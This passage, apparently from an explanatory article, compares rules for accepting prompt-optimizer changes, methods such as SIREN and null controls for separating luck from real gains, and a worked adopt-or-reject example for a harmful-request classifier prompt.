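| Greedy | −0.47 | 7.2 | 69 | 19 |
| McNemar | +0.06 | 2.0 | 3 | 0 |
| Select-then-confirm | +0.06 | 5.6 | 31 | 5 |
| Bayes gate | +0.28 | 5.0 | 50 | 15 |
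| PACE | +0.02 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

(Effects and gains are in percentage points. The whole-run gains are averages over the four pre-registered settings. "Harmful" means any drop on 600 held-out items, so some of these changes may be harmless.)

Both studies found that, on single decisions, greedy acceptance lowered accuracy and stricter rules avoided the loss, mostly by accepting fewer changes. Over whole runs, greedy acceptance kept more harmful changes than any other rule but had the highest average gain, because it also kept many useful changes on TREC. The McNemar rule accepted only three changes in 640 rounds. None was harmful, but on TREC it ended 7.4 points behind greedy acceptance with the smaller model and 12.3 points behind with the larger one. On Banking77, where there was little to gain, it accepted no changes, so it lost no accuracy.

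A strict rule therefore works well when the available improvements are very large or absent, as in ZayxShawn's two main tests. It misses gains when the improvements are moderate and the selection set is too small to confirm them. ZayxShawn found a milder version of this problem when the planted instruction was less damaging, with PACE gaining 14 points and greedy acceptance gaining 18.

How the loops reused scores may also explain part of the difference. Hu and Tang's loops scored each prompt once per item and stored the results, which allowed lock-in. PACE's published procedure rescores the incumbent in every comparison. If ZayxShawn's greedy loop also rescored the incumbent, randomness in the answers would have given each new candidate another chance to win by luck. This would help explain why it accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, while Hu and Tang's greedy loops accepted about two.

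The whole-run results don't rule out a benefit from stricter rules, because the pooled comparison between the Bayes gate and greedy acceptance had 80% power only for an advantage of 3.2 points or more. The gate also depended on its pilot. On GSM8K, where the pilot was a single run, the gate ended 5.7 points below greedy acceptance. A good pilot requires a large evaluation set, and a developer with such a set could use it for selection instead.

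Lu, Ossowski and colleagues (2026), in *HERO*, built a less strict paired rule into an optimizer for prompts that produce database queries and Python code. It divides the data into three sets:

1. Programs generated for the first set show the rewriting model what succeeded and what failed.
2. The second set determines whether to accept a candidate, which must beat the current prompt by a minimum margin on the same items. The software spends most of its evaluations on the leading candidate and on rivals that might still overtake it.
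3. The third set determines the final choice among all the prompts that passed.

The last step can return to an earlier prompt if later changes hurt performance, which addresses overtuning. This step requires more data than using a single selection set, and when a benchmark was too small, Lu and colleagues reused the second set for the final choice. Their prompts scored an average of 7.6 points higher than the starting prompts on four benchmarks. That gain reflects the whole method, including its detailed feedback, so it doesn't show how much the acceptance rule contributed.

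### Is this version better, or does the procedure usually help?

An audit set tests one finished version. Someone who plans to run the same optimizer on many tasks, or to choose between two, needs to know how good an optimizer's results are on average. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, define this as the returned version's expected score on new data, averaged over possible selection sets and random choices in the search.

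Measuring that average directly means running the optimizer many times. Their method, SIREN, estimates a related quantity from one completed search:

1. Freeze a shortlist of candidates and collect evaluation items that the search never used.
2. Split the items at random into two halves. Score every candidate on the first half and give higher-scoring candidates more weight.
3. Use those weights to average the candidates' scores on the second half.
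4. Repeat with ten different splits and average the results.

SIREN then calculates a confidence interval by randomly reweighting the evaluation items many times. This accounts for an item's effect on both the weights and the scores, and doesn't require another search.

Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions with eleven models, two search methods and four budgets, or 176 combinations. For a reference value, they averaged the result of the same weighting rule over 100,000 splits. The shortlist's highest score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference, depending on the subject and search method, while SIREN's average was within 0.2 points of it. In 109 combinations, the highest score led to the same conclusion as the reference about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt. SIREN did so in 167.

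Close agreement is unsurprising, because SIREN and the reference use the same rule. The rule itself is a poor match for what most developers do. It is a softmax:

weight of a candidate = e^(score / temperature) / sum of e^(score / temperature) over all candidates

The main experiments used a temperature of 1. At that temperature, two candidates with scores of 0.30 and 0.25 receive weights of 0.51 and 0.49, so the reference is close to the plain average of the shortlist. But a developer would normally deploy the candidate that scored 0.30, and any real advantage it has over the average counts as bias in this comparison.

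Another method in the same experiments helps separate luck from real differences by picking the best candidate on half of the items, scoring it on the other half, and averaging the results over repeated splits.

| Subject and search method | Highest score, above the reference | Winner's held-out score, above the reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | 3.06 | 2.25 | 0.81 |
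| Mathematics, DSPy | 1.43 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Law, random search | 1.90 | 1.17 | 0.73 |
| Law, DSPy | 1.01 | 0.08 | 0.93 |

(All figures are in percentage points. DSPy is a software library that includes prompt optimizers.)

The last column is a rough estimate of how much luck inflated the highest score. For mathematics with random search, most of the 3-point "bias" was a real difference between the winner and the rest of the shortlist. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison mixes estimation error with differences between reporting rules, and also compare each method with its own target.

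Lowering the temperature to 0.01 would give the better of the two candidates 99% of the weight. But the softer rule is meant to make intervals more reliable when candidates are nearly tied. In simulations of near-ties, intervals based on picking a single winner contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time, compared with at least 93.7% for the softmax rule.

SIREN's interval also leaves out differences between searches, because it treats the shortlist as fixed. Only repeated runs can measure those differences. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on its own solutions to mathematics problems in two ways. Keeping solutions that reached the correct answer raised accuracy by 5.6 to 6.9 points in all three runs. Keeping solutions that matched the model's most common answer changed accuracy by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points in its three runs.

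A developer who had seen only the first run of the second method would have concluded that it works. Xu and colleagues recommend at least three runs, all scored on the same problems. Three runs are enough to reveal instability but too few to measure the average effect well. The second method's 95% interval for that average runs from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 9.

### Null controls

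A null control applies the same evaluation used on the real case to one where no gain is possible, so any measured gain must be false. The refugee simulation was a null control because no assignment could raise employment.

Xu and colleagues evaluated an untrained model twice, as if training had happened in between. With one answer to each of 200 problems and random sampling switched off, the model appeared to learn six problems and lose nine. Much of this variation came from how the server grouped requests. In a separate test, sending requests one at a time reduced changed results from 16 to 4. When the researchers drew 128 answers per problem and checked whether the model usually got it right, they found only one apparent loss and no gains.

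A null control can be noisy too. Xu and colleagues examined a common measure that counts a problem as newly solvable if the original model failed all 128 attempts and the trained model succeeded at least once. By this measure, the untrained model "newly solved" 7 of 25 problems. Requiring two successes removed all seven, but across 110 comparisons among 11 evaluations of the same untrained model, the stricter measure still had a false rate of 5.8%. Estimates based on four of those evaluations ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%, and a stable estimate required nine.

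A study with many runs may already include these repetitions, because each run usually begins with an independent evaluation of the same starting version.

A null control can also strengthen the evidence that training did real damage. On 1,163 problems chosen to be near the limit of the model's ability, 106 went from solved to unsolved after the model trained on its own correct solutions. When Xu and colleagues evaluated the untrained model the same number of times, a median of 8 went from solved to unsolved. The training therefore damaged performance on some problems, even though average accuracy rose by 5.6 points in that run.

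A developer can use scores already in the log to estimate the effect of luck in the choice of items, which scoring one prompt twice on the same items doesn't reveal. For each item, the developer shuffles the scores at random among the starting prompt and the candidates, then picks the best candidate as usual. Repeating this many times shows how large a lead over the starting prompt would be common if all the versions were equally good. The shuffle needs no model calls, but it covers only one round. For a whole reinforcement learning run, training with random rewards is a closer equivalent, but it requires another full run.

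### Independent grading

Audit sets, repeated runs and null controls can all fail to reveal a grader's bias toward one version's style, so the developer still needs an independent grader, preferably one who doesn't know which version produced each answer. A second grading model is cheaper than a person, but it may have the same bias.

For a classifier with two categories, this check can be small, because only the labels of items on which the two versions disagree affect the difference between their scores. If two prompts disagree on 60 of 600 requests, a person can check those 60 labels and ignore the other 540. Free-text answers take more work. A biased grader can wrongly pass or fail both versions' answers to the same question, so a person also needs to check answers that received the same grade.

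The measurement can also fail for one version and not the other. Xu and colleagues limited the length of answers, and training on a stronger model's solutions made the student's answers much longer. The share cut off by the limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3%, which made their most effective method look the most destructive. In another run, the accuracy of the model's majority answers, which supplied its reward, rose from 77.9% to 85.1% between two rounds. Meanwhile, the share of evaluation answers that were cut off rose from 47% to 96% as the model began repeating itself endlessly. Recording answer lengths takes almost no effort and would reveal both problems.

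### Adopt, reject or undecided

In the harmful-request classifier example, suppose the developer decides, before looking at any held-out scores, that a longer prompt is worth running only if it raises accuracy by at least 1 point, and that recall must not fall by 5 points or more. This gives three possible decisions:

- Adopt the new prompt if the 95% interval for the change in accuracy is entirely above zero, the measured gain is at least 1 point, and the interval for recall excludes a loss of 5 points or more.
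- Reject it if the interval for accuracy excludes a gain of 1 point, or the interval for recall lies entirely below a 5-point loss.
- Otherwise the result is undecided. Keep the starting prompt, and collect more data if the possible gain justifies the cost.

On the 600 held-out requests, the new prompt scored 2 points lower than the original, with an interval from −4.5 to 0.5. Under the rule, the new prompt is rejected because a gain of 1 point is unlikely, even though the test hasn't shown that the new prompt is worse.

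The developer then asks a colleague to check the labels of the 60 discordant requests without knowing which prompt gave which verdict. Five labels are wrong. Correcting them switches the right answer from the starting prompt's to the new prompt's on four requests and the other way on one. The starting prompt is now right on 33 of the 60 and the new prompt on 27. The new prompt's loss shrinks to 1 point, with an interval from −3.5 to 1.5, so the decision changes to undecided.

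To settle the question, the developer scores both prompts on 2,000 fresh requests and uses only those results, because adding them to the first 600 and testing again would make a false positive more likely. After another label check, there are 200 requests that only one prompt gets right, 108 for the starting prompt and 92 for the new one. The new prompt therefore scores 0.8 points lower, with an interval for the difference from −2.2 to 0.6, and the developer rejects it. This second test took 4,000 additional classifier calls and 200 label checks.

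Suppose a second run of the optimizer produces another prompt. On a different set of 600 requests with checked labels, it fixes 42 mistakes and introduces 18, so accuracy rises by 4 points, with an interval from 1.5 to 6.5. But only 60 of the requests are harmful. The new prompt misses five of these that the starting prompt caught and catches one that the starting prompt missed, so recall falls by 6.7 points. The interval for the change in recall is roughly −14.5 to 1.2. Because it includes losses both above and below the 5-point limit, the result is undecided despite the clear gain in accuracy.

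The developer collects another 400 harmful requests, enough to decide on recall from those alone. The second prompt catches 22 that the starting prompt missed and misses 18 that it caught. Recall rises by 1 point, with an interval from −2.1 to 4.1. The interval excludes a 5-point loss, so the developer adopts the second prompt. One rejected prompt and one adopted prompt are too few to show whether the optimizer usually helps on this task.
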